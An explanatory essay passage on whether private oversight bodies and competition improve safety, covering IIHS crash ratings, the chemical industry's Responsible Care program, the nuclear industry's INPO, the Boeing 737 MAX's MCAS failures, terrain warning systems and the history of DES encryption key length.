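*IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) compared driver deaths with the number of drivers in police-reported frontal crashes, adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of good-rated cars were 12 percent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The risk was 11 percent lower in acceptable-rated cars and 5 percent lower in marginal-rated ones, though the 5 percent difference was not statistically significant.

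Federal crash records don't identify small overlap crashes, so the 12 percent is an average over all frontal crashes. If the whole benefit came from small overlap crashes, and these caused a quarter of the deaths, a good rating would have to cut the risk of dying in them by about half (12 ÷ 25). That would be a large effect, and some of it may not come from the structure the test measures. Good ratings became common over time, so good-rated cars tend to be newer designs, with other improvements that the study's adjustments may not capture. Cars rated acceptable also showed almost all of the measured benefit, so it is unclear whether the extra work needed for a good rating saved many more drivers.

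### The 48,352 lives

For the thirtieth anniversary of its crash tests, IIHS estimated how many lives they had saved. The answer, from Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, was 48,352 between 1999 and 2024. They used this formula for each test and year:

lives saved = *D* × *E* × (*G* − *G₀*) ÷ (1 − *E* × *G*)

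*D* is the number of people who died that year in the kind of crash the test covers. *E*, the effectiveness, is how much lower the death rate is in good-rated cars than in all lower-rated ones. *G* is the share of rated cars on the road that are rated good, and *G₀* is that share in the baseline year, usually when the test began. Dividing *D* by 1 − *E* × *G* gives the number of people who would have died if no car had been rated good.

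Suppose that 1,000 people die in a year, that effectiveness is 0.4, and that the share of good cars has risen from 0.2 to 0.9. With no good cars, 1,000 ÷ 0.64, or about 1,563 people, would have died. With the original share of 0.2, 8 percent fewer would have died, or about 1,438. The rise in the share therefore saved about 438 lives.

But the tests saved all 438 of those lives only if the share would otherwise have stayed at 0.2. If it would have reached 0.55 anyway, about 1,219 people would have died without the tests, and the tests saved about 219, half as many. Schumacher and colleagues, who work for IIHS, assume that the share would never have risen without its tests. Simons and colleagues make much the same assumption when they credit lives to federal rules. Anyone who accepts both counts could be counting some lives twice.

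How reasonable the assumption is depends on the test:

| Test | Introduced | Estimated lives saved, 1999–2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate overlap, front | 1995 | 24,920 |
| Side | 2003 | 18,224 |
| Small overlap, driver's side | 2012 | 3,592 |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 1,432 |
| Small overlap, passenger's side | 2017 | 185 |

The results for the seven SUVs suggest that few cars would have passed the small overlap test within four years if nobody had run it. But the two small overlap tests account for less than 8 percent of the total. More than half comes from the moderate overlap test, and the assumption that few cars would have passed without IIHS is much weaker there. Other countries also used that kind of test, which is how Mueller explains the RAV4's good result on the untested side. Makers who sold the same models abroad would have had a reason to pass it without IIHS.

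The effectiveness figures are also rough, because they don't account for drivers' ages or vehicles' weights. For the driver's-side small overlap test, the study uses 20 percent for people wearing belts and 25 percent for people without them. Replacing both with Teoh and Monfort's 12 percent would roughly halve the number of lives the study credits that test with saving. For side crashes, however, earlier research that did account for age and weight found effects about as large as those the study uses.

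In the study, the moderate overlap test appears to be more than twice as effective for unbelted people (44 percent) as for belted ones (19 percent). Some of that difference is probably an artifact of dividing deaths by the number of registered vehicles. People in lower-rated cars wear belts less often, so those cars would have more unbelted deaths per vehicle even if they protected people equally well. The same flaw makes the figure for belted people too low, so the flaw's overall effect is hard to judge.

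In other ways the study may undercount. It leaves out deaths with no record of belt use, and improvements to models that IIHS never rated. To avoid crediting the tests with the benefits of side airbags, it also leaves out later models without side airbags, although the tests probably encouraged makers to fit them. NHTSA doesn't credit IIHS's tests separately in its own count of lives saved, because that count already includes many of the improvements that makers were introducing at the same time.

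The total falls to about 24,000 if half of the improvement in every test would have happened anyway, and to about 12,000 if three-quarters would have. Even the lower figure is more than twice the roughly 5,000 American lives that Volvo's head start may have saved. IIHS cost its members about $600 million over the period, and IIHS (2026) compares this with $538 billion in benefits to claim a nearly 900-fold return. That ratio leaves out what car makers and their customers paid for the stronger cars, so it is a better measure of the value of publishing ratings than of the cost of making cars safer.

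### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried to regulate itself through an agreement among its companies. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In the United States, favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones. In 1989 the main American trade association adopted a program called Responsible Care, which had started in Canada, and made it a condition of membership.

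The program's six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose how much and what kind, and using less office paper could have counted. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the assessment. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by 2000 the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

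*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether this worked, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 American plants, belonging to about 1,500 companies, reported to the Environmental Protection Agency for 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

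Members started out dirtier than comparable companies and improved more slowly. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but only the non-members' progress sped up after 1990. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about saying that the program had made members worse, but they found no sign that it had made them better. Their explanation is that outsiders couldn't tell a careless member from a careful one, so a careless company could join, benefit from the others' reputation and change little.

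Such comparisons are risky because companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems joined to get help, the program would look bad even if it helped them. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, added that King and Lenox's production data were noisy and that few plants had joined or left during the study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger predicted whether a company would join from facts that shouldn't directly affect the plant in question, such as conditions at the company's other plants. The published version, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to similar plants. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 percent a year, so the increase was equal to about four years of progress.

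The result for accidents was the opposite of the result for pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a figure of only 0.66, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. One plausible explanation for why accidents and pollution differed is that members had their own reasons to take the advice on accidents, since an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbors.

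From 2005 the program required outside auditors to certify its members. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, found none on emissions either. An auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure for reducing waste even if the company produces as much waste as before. These results don't rule out a small benefit.

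Responsible Care did seem to help the industry's reputation. Barnett and King report in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the program began, an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others. That was one of the program's original aims, and the industry could achieve it without making its plants cleaner.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American nuclear utilities had a similar problem after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, because an accident at one plant could ruin all of them. That October, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and in December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees describes a transformation in nuclear safety and treats INPO as a surprising success.

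INPO inspects plants. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described the process while looking for a model for the oil industry. About 20 inspectors, many on loan from other utilities, spent two weeks at each site every two years. INPO then graded the site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. At dinner afterwards, INPO announced only the plants with a 1, an honor one former executive compared to an Academy Award.

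The public never saw the grades, but the utilities' mutual insurance company could, and it charged lower premiums for plants with the best grades. It would also have considered dropping any utility that left INPO. When INPO found serious problems at a plant, it told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close the plant.

The usual example of INPO's power is the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. According to the oil spill commission, INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant, and several executives at its owner, Philadelphia Electric, eventually lost their jobs. But INPO's own chronology, which the company forwarded to the NRC in Austin (1988), shows that the plant kept running despite earlier warnings and poor ratings from INPO. INPO warned the company's top managers in December 1984 that performance was declining, then gave the plant a 5 after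 an evaluation in December 1985 and a 4 in late 1986.

The NRC ordered the shutdown in March 1987 because of reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first told the company's management, without success. In the company's later investigation, at least one person said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

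More than two years of private warnings had failed to fix the plant. INPO had more success once the NRC had closed the plant and the company needed the NRC's approval to reopen it. Philadelphia Electric at first blamed the operators. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the head of a committee of the company's board that the fault lay with corporate management, and asked the company to show the letter to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. INPO knew enough to identify the problem, but the managers could ignore it until the NRC closed their plant.

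It is harder to test whether INPO made the industry as a whole safer, and the evidence for its good reputation is weaker than the evidence for Responsible Care's poor one. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer after the 1980s, but the NRC was regulating the same plants, and operators were gaining experience. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when almost every company joins a program at the same time, researchers have nobody to compare the members with. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticized some INPO inspections as too lenient and questioned whether a body that the industry pays for can be impartial.

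### What a private body needs

The three bodies differ in several ways that could explain their results:

| | IIHS | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who runs it | A nonprofit that car insurers fund | The chemical companies' trade association | A nonprofit that nuclear utilities fund |
| What it assesses | How cars perform in crashes | Companies' reports on their own practices | How plants operate, through inspections |
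| Who sees the results | Everyone | The association | Chief executives and the insurer, plus the NRC in serious cases |
| Cost of a bad result | Lost sales and awards | Pressure and offers of help from other members | Embarrassment, higher premiums and possible closure |

Three bodies are too few to show which of these differences matters most, so evidence from within each case is more useful. Peach Bottom's managers resisted INPO's criticism until the regulator closed the plant, and adding auditors to Responsible Care had no measurable effect.

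Public scores don't seem to be essential, since INPO kept its grades secret. They are useful when the people who see them can act on them. A car buyer can choose a better-rated model, but a household in the 1980s couldn't easily choose its electricity by the safety of the nuclear plant. With both IIHS and INPO, someone outside the company measures its performance, and someone else can penalize it for a bad result. King and Lenox likewise suggested that self-regulation may need sanctions from "informed outsiders".

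A private body can sometimes make an industry safer without a regulator. Car makers changed 97 vehicles even though there was no federal small overlap crash test. But car buyers were paying for their own protection. Customers have much less reason to punish a chemical company for pollution that harms other people, so a private body in that industry probably needs government backing.

Insurers help make an industry safer if they lose money from accidents but not from exposing bad products. Car insurers are in that position, so they are free to embarrass any car maker. A chemical trade association that exposes a member damages the industry reputation it exists to protect. The nuclear insurer falls in between. The utilities own it, and it covers damage to their plants, while federal law limits what they owe the public after an accident. Its premiums give utilities a reason to avoid breakdowns,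 but a weaker reason to protect people living nearby.

Other industries may find INPO difficult to copy. The oil spill commission wanted a similar institute for offshore drilling, but it warned that oil companies use more varied technology, keep more secrets from each other and worry about antitrust law. It also ruled out the American Petroleum Institute as the inspector, because that group lobbies for the industry and has opposed safety rules. Nuclear utilities, by contrast, ran similar reactors, and regulation limited competition between them, so a utility could lend its best engineers to a struggling plant in another state without losing customers to it.

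## Do aviation's safety rules hold when competition tightens?

Unlike American nuclear utilities, Airbus and Boeing compete for almost every large order. Their industry has some of the strictest safety rules anywhere, but those rules failed with Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed twice within five months, killing 346 people. But the industry, under the same American regulator, also adopted a cockpit warning system that has almost ended one of the main kinds of airline crash.

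### Who approves an airliner's software

A new airliner can't carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. For software, the agency relies on DO-178, a standard written by RTCA, a private nonprofit whose committees include manufacturers, airlines and officials. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts the current version, DO-178C, as one way to meet the agency's rules. Manufacturers may propose another way, but those who choose DO-178C must follow every part that applies to them. European regulators use nearly identical guidance, so the standard shapes airliner software in both the United States and Europe.

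DO-178 doesn't tell programmers what to write. According to EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, it sets objectives for the development process, activities that can meet them, and the evidence a maker must keep. The number of objectives depends on how much harm a failure could do. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance* gives these figures:

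| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

An independent check means that someone other than the author does the checking, as Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains. (Ansys counts 30 such objectives at level A.)

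DO-178 has two limits that matter for the MAX. Engineers must first judge how bad a failure would be, and if they underestimate it, the software gets too little scrutiny. The standard is also mainly a way to ensure that software does what its designers specified, so good programmers can follow it and still produce dangerous software if the specification is dangerous.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so for more than fifty years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of its work. Under a program it set up in 2005, Boeing engineers called authorized representatives act on the FAA's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. They know the aircraft better than any official could, and regulators in other countries have similar arrangements. But these engineers judge their own employer's work, unlike a nuclear plant's peer inspectors, who come from other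 companies. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had perceived "undue pressure".

### The order that changed Boeing's plans

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that were expected to burn up to 15 percent less fuel. Boeing's competing plane was the 737, which had first flown in the 1960s. In January 2011 James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's airliner business, told employees that the company would probably not put new engines on the 737. He expected Boeing to build an all-new small plane instead, perhaps by the end of the decade.

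American Airlines had bought only Boeings for more than ten years. That spring its chief executive called Boeing's to warn that American was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, repeats this account from the *New York Times*. In July American ordered 260 Airbuses, including 130 A320neos, and agreed to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing didn't launch until August. One analyst estimated that re-engining would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

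(The committee's Democratic staff wrote its report, so its judgments are partisan, but it draws on some 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others.)

Airlines also wanted to save on training. If the MAX handled like the previous 737, pilots could switch to it after a short computer course, without time in a flight simulator. Boeing made this a design objective. In December 2011 it promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 on firm order and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

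### MCAS and its one sensor

The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing had to mount the MAX's larger engines further forward and higher up. In some conditions this made the nose tend to rise, which can lead to a stall, where the wings lose their lift. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

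MCAS pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor reported too high an *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, it did this only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel, but MCAS pushed the nose down again if the sensor still reported a high angle five seconds later.

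Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight and never compared the two. If the sensor in use stuck at a high reading, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down on a plane that was flying normally.

People at Boeing came close to seeing the danger several times:

- In November 2012 a test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and found the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes a response within four seconds.
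- In June 2013 employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and more training. One of the authorized representatives agreed.
- In December 2015 another representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.
- In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, engineers asked about repeated activations and faulty readings. Colleagues decided that crews could cope.

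The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA about the 2012 test, although at least four authorized representatives knew of it.

In March 2016 Boeing made MCAS more powerful, extending it to lower speeds and raising the maximum distance it could move the stabilizer in one activation from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the redesign.

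### Why "major" was the wrong class

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". The rating relied on simulator sessions in which the stabilizer started moving by itself and pilots had to respond. The NTSB found that these sessions left out the other effects of a faulty sensor. In the real failure, the control column also shakes to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit show different speeds and altitudes. Pilots in the air therefore had to deal with several problems at once, with no obvious sign that they had a common cause.

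Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognize the movement and counter it immediately. The assumption was consistent with FAA guidance, and Boeing used it for all its models. The NTSB says that after the 2016 redesign, pilots repeated the assessment in a simulator and Boeing kept the same class. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure says that Boeing did no new analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed.

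The hazard class assigned to an MCAS failure largely determined whether one sensor was enough. Regulators tolerate a "major" failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, but a catastrophic one only about once in a billion. CNN counted 216 American reports since 2004 of angle-of-attack sensors failing or needing repair or adjustment. US airlines fly very roughly 18 million hours a year, which works out to nearly one report per million hours. Many of those faults would not have triggered MCAS, and airlines surely left others unreported. Even so, a failure rate of that order is well within the limit for a "major" hazard but hundreds of times too high for a catastrophic one. FAA rules also don't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however rare. An honest "catastrophic" rating would have forced Boeing to use both sensors or redesign the system.

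On both flights that crashed, MCAS did what Boeing's engineers had specified for a high sensor reading, so more careful programming wouldn't have helped.

### Two crashes

In October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a refurbished sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. On the next flight MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, worked out what was happening. The crew stopped the nose-down movements by cutting electric power to the stabilizer, and landed safely in Jakarta. But the captain did not write in the maintenance log that the control column had shaken or that the crew had used the switches to cut the power.

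The next morning, October 29, a different crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Both Lion Air crews initially took about eight seconds to respond, according to the South China Morning Post's *Indonesia’s Lion Air crash report calls for redesign of Boeing 737 MAX*. In a simulator test after the crash, the control column became too heavy to move after two activations without a response.

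The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but because of a software error the warning worked only on planes with an optional display. Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019) reports that Lion Air hadn't bought that display. A working alert might have led mechanics to the bad sensor. Boeing had discovered the software error in August 2017, planned to fix it in 2020, and told neither the airlines nor the FAA until after the crash.

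On March 10, 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX read 59 degrees too high just after takeoff. The crew cut the power to the stabilizer, as Boeing and the FAA had advised after the first crash. By then the nose was so far down that they had to keep pulling hard on the column. The flight data suggest that they turned the power back on to correct this, and MCAS activated again. All 157 people on board died. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on March 13.

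The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, lists nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes several of them, including the reliance on a single sensor and the missing log entries. Some commentators blamed the airlines and their pilots, and better maintenance and a fuller log could well have prevented the first crash. But a plane that needs an extra pilot in the cockpit to be safe is badly designed.

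### Competition, Boeing or the regulator?

Competition led Boeing to build the 737 MAX. Without American Airlines' order, Boeing might well have waited to build an all-new plane, which would not have required fitting modern engines under a wing from the 1960s. Competition also made Boeing hurry. Managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the testing of the plane's electronics. In 2013 management rejected an engineer's request for a second, computed source of airspeed data, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

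Yet competition left Boeing more room than this suggests. Moody's, the credit-rating agency, estimated that Boeing earned $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. If that holds for Southwest's planes, Boeing could have given Southwest the $1 million discount and still made a good profit. Southwest also had little reason to switch to Airbus over simulator time, because it flew only 737s and switching would have required far more retraining than a session in a MAX simulator. American could more credibly threaten to leave because it was already buying Airbuses.

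MCAS's reliance on a single sensor is the strongest evidence against Boeing itself, since each plane already carried a second one. Boeing had used two sensors in an earlier version of MCAS on the KC-46, a tanker for the US Air Force, so it knew how to do it. Military requirements differed, and comparing the sensors on the MAX might have required a new alert, which could have threatened the training goal. But Boeing had the money to take that risk. It spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks from 2013 to 2019, over four times the estimated cost of a new airliner.

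Airbus was under the same pressure to offer cheap planes quickly and spare pilots retraining. It also put new engines on an existing plane instead of designing a new one, but it didn't end up with anything like MCAS. Its computers compare readings from three angle-of-attack sensors, so one faulty sensor can't normally push the nose down, although two can. In 2014, two sensors froze on a Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao, and the plane's stall protection put it into a steep descent until the crew switched off some of the equipment feeding it data. Nobody died, and regulators issued emergency instructions within weeks.

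This shows that competition didn't make a design like MCAS inevitable, but it is weaker evidence of which company cared more about safety. The Airbus A320, designed in the 1980s, had computerized controls and more space under the wing, so larger engines caused fewer problems. Airbus had also moved first and could set its own schedule while Boeing was catching up.

The FAA could have stopped Boeing, but it had delegated much of the MAX's certification to the company. Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing told the FAA little about MCAS, and the FAA's own offices shared information badly. Even after the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review found gaps in what Boeing had disclosed but no violation of the rules. An FAA risk analysis from December 2018 estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's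 lifetime. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Boeing's choices seem to deserve most of the blame, because it had safer options it could afford. Competition made the dangerous options tempting, and because oversight was weak, nobody outside the company reversed its choices. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, around fifty times the most it could have owed Southwest. But managers who believed that pilots would handle a failure didn't expect such losses, and so weren't deterred by them.

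### New rules and old pressures

The FAA let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020. The FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022) lists MCAS's use of a single angle-of-attack sensor as the first safety issue. MCAS now compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading, and pilots must train in a simulator.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with those employees face fines. The agency must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates work on a critical design feature. These provisions closely match the failures behind MCAS, though the FAA can still delegate certification work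 to manufacturers.

Congress soon relaxed one part of the law under commercial pressure. The 737 is Boeing's only airliner without a modern system for sorting and ranking cockpit alerts, because the FAA had accepted that adding one to the MAX would be impractical and expensive. The law barred the FAA from certifying new models without such a system after December 2022. Boeing hadn't finished two versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them. In return, it required Boeing to make the MAX safer by adding a computed check on the angle-of-attack sensors and a way to silence false stall warnings, including on existing planes.

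The criminal case against Boeing ended without a trial. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, and the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing kept to the agreement. Days before that period ended in January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers had left out its bolts. A manager at the MAX factory had warned his superiors in 2018 that production pressure was endangering quality. The department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. The department then asked to drop the case, and in November 2025 the judge granted the request despite disagreeing with it (Wicho, 2025, *Boeing se libra, probablemente para siempre, del juicio*).

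By late 2026, Boeing had paid heavily, but the people who ran it had mostly escaped legal consequences. In civil court, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*). A Delaware court dismissed a suit that sought to hold Boeing's directors and officers responsible for the problems that led up to the Alaska Airlines accident (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

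After the panel blew out, the FAA capped MAX production and sent more inspectors to the factory. In September 2025 it again began letting Boeing share the final safety sign-off on individual planes, which the FAA had taken over after the crashes.

### A warning before the mountain

In the 1960s airline crews regularly flew undamaged planes into mountains, hills or water, usually at night or in bad weather. The industry calls this *controlled flight into terrain*. According to Aviation Week's *Don Bateman, ‘Father’ Of Terrain Awareness Warning Systems, Dies At 91*, it happened about 1.5 times per million departures.

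Don Bateman, an engineer at a company that later became part of Honeywell, thought a machine could warn crews who were about to fly into the ground. Scandinavian Airlines, which had lost a plane this way in Turkey in 1960, was the first airline to work with him (Grams luftfartsblogg, 2016). Their device used a radio altimeter, which measures a plane's height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. By the early 1970s Bateman's team had developed the device into the ground-proximity warning system. It tracks how fast the height is shrinking, and a recorded voice calls "Pull up!" if the plane is sinking too quickly or the ground is rising toward it.

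The altimeter measures height only directly below the plane, so it gives little warning of steep ground ahead. Suppose a plane is flying level at 250 knots, or about 420 feet per second, 1,500 feet above a valley floor, toward a slope that rises one foot for every three feet forward. The plane will hit the ground 4,500 feet past the base of the slope, less than 11 seconds after the altimeter first detects any rise. The system needs part of that time to confirm the danger, and the crew needs the rest to react. Early versions also gave false alarms, so some pilots learned to ignore them.

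In December 1974 a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a Virginia mountain, killing 92 people. That month the FAA became the first regulator to order airlines to install ground proximity warning systems. Scandinavian Airlines had been working on the idea for years, but most of the world's airlines installed the system because regulators required it.

In the 1990s, Bateman's team developed an enhanced version that could detect terrain ahead of the plane. It finds the plane's position by satellite and compares its path with a digital map of the world's terrain, so it can warn about a mountain up to a minute before impact. Building the map was the hard part, and the team filled many of its gaps with Soviet military maps that came on the market after the Soviet Union collapsed.

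A crash again helped spread the technology. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, killing 159 people. Its older warning system sounded only about 12 seconds before impact. The airline was among the first to order the map-based version, and U.S. investigators urged the FAA to require it if it proved effective. In March 2000 the FAA required it for most turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats, according to NBAA's *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems*.

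By 2015 the rate of these crashes had fallen to 0.15 per million departures, a tenth of what it was in the 1960s. NBAA cites a 2020 Airbus study that found an 89 percent fall from the 1999 rate of 0.18 per million flight hours. The warnings explain only part of the decline, because navigation, air traffic control and pilot training improved over the same decades. Aviation Week reports that most of the remaining crashes happened in places that didn't require the system. This is good evidence that the warnings worked, though those places probably also had older planes and poorer navigation aids.

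It is less certain how much depended on Bateman's company. By its own account in Honeywell's *Don Bateman's Brainchild Still Saving Lives After 50 Years*, the company conceived the first system and paid for its development. But others had seen the need. According to Uniting Aviation's *Aviation Safety*, a study of crashes in the late 1960s had concluded that a warning would prevent most of them. Rivals were selling map-based systems by the early 2000s. Unlike Volvo with its seat belt, Honeywell sued some of them for infringing its patents.

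Even a short head start would have saved many people, though. The old rate was 15 crashes per ten million departures, and the 2015 rate was one or two. If airlines make ten million flights a year, warnings account for half of the improvement, and Bateman's team introduced them two years early, the team prevented about 13 crashes. That would be well over 500 deaths if each crash killed 50 people. The popular claim that Bateman saved more lives than anyone else in aviation counts all the years since, including those when airlines would otherwise have been using someone else's system.

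Competition favored Bateman's ground-proximity warning system. His employer sold the boxes, so every mandate enlarged its market, whereas Boeing stood to lose money if the FAA looked closely at MCAS. Competing airlines had to buy the boxes at the same time, so none lost business by paying for them. The FAA could also test a warning system by flying it toward a hill, but to judge MCAS it needed to know what Boeing's engineers had learned in their own simulators.

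## Can one organization's choices settle how encryption is used?

People disagree about whether stronger encryption makes the world safer, though everyone agrees that keeping airliners from hitting mountains does. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It protects payments, medical records and private conversations from thieves and hostile governments, but it also protects criminals. With *end-to-end* encryption, only the sender and recipient hold the keys, so even the company that carries a message can't read it.

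Police want warrants to work online as they do elsewhere. In Martin (2026), *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, a British government spokesperson points out that a judge can already authorize access to a criminal's home, parcels or car. Companies that can read messages can also search them for images of child abuse. Opponents reply that nobody knows how to build a way in that only the police can use. In 2024, American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies, including their systems for court-ordered wiretaps. Officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

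Both concerns are serious, and how to balance them depends partly on values. Establishing who decided how much encryption ordinary people use requires historical evidence.

### A standard with a short key

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a US agency, asked for an encryption method for sensitive but unclassified data. IBM later submitted a design. The bureau asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, to assess it. In 1977 IBM's design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and both federal agencies and banks adopted it.

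Critics distrusted DES because its key was only 56 bits (zeros and ones) long, while an earlier IBM cipher had used 128. They also distrusted its *S-boxes*, the tables DES uses to replace one group of bits with another, because IBM had altered them without fully explaining why. Some suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables.

They were right about the key but wrong about the tables. Around 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published *differential cryptanalysis*, a method of finding a key by comparing the encrypted versions of pairs of slightly different messages. It easily broke several other ciphers, but DES resisted it well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained that the team had known of the method by 1974, had chosen the tables to resist it, and had kept quiet at the NSA's request.

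Accounts differ on the NSA's role in shortening the key. A Senate committee reported in 1978 that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough, while an IBM designer insisted that the agency hadn't dictated anything. According to a declassified NSA history, the agency wanted to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides compromised on 56.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. For a machine that tries 90 billion keys a second, the average search would take:

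| Key length | Where it was used or proposed | Average search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | Usual limit for exported American software in the 1990s | 6 seconds |
| 48 bits | The NSA's preference for DES | 26 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 4.6 days |
| 64 bits | IBM's design before the compromise | 3.2 years |
| 80 bits | The Clipper chip, a later NSA design | About 200,000 years |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine of about this speed in 1998 for less than $250,000. It found a DES key in 56 hours. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months, keeping the eight bits that IBM gave up would have delayed a search this fast at this price by about 12 years.

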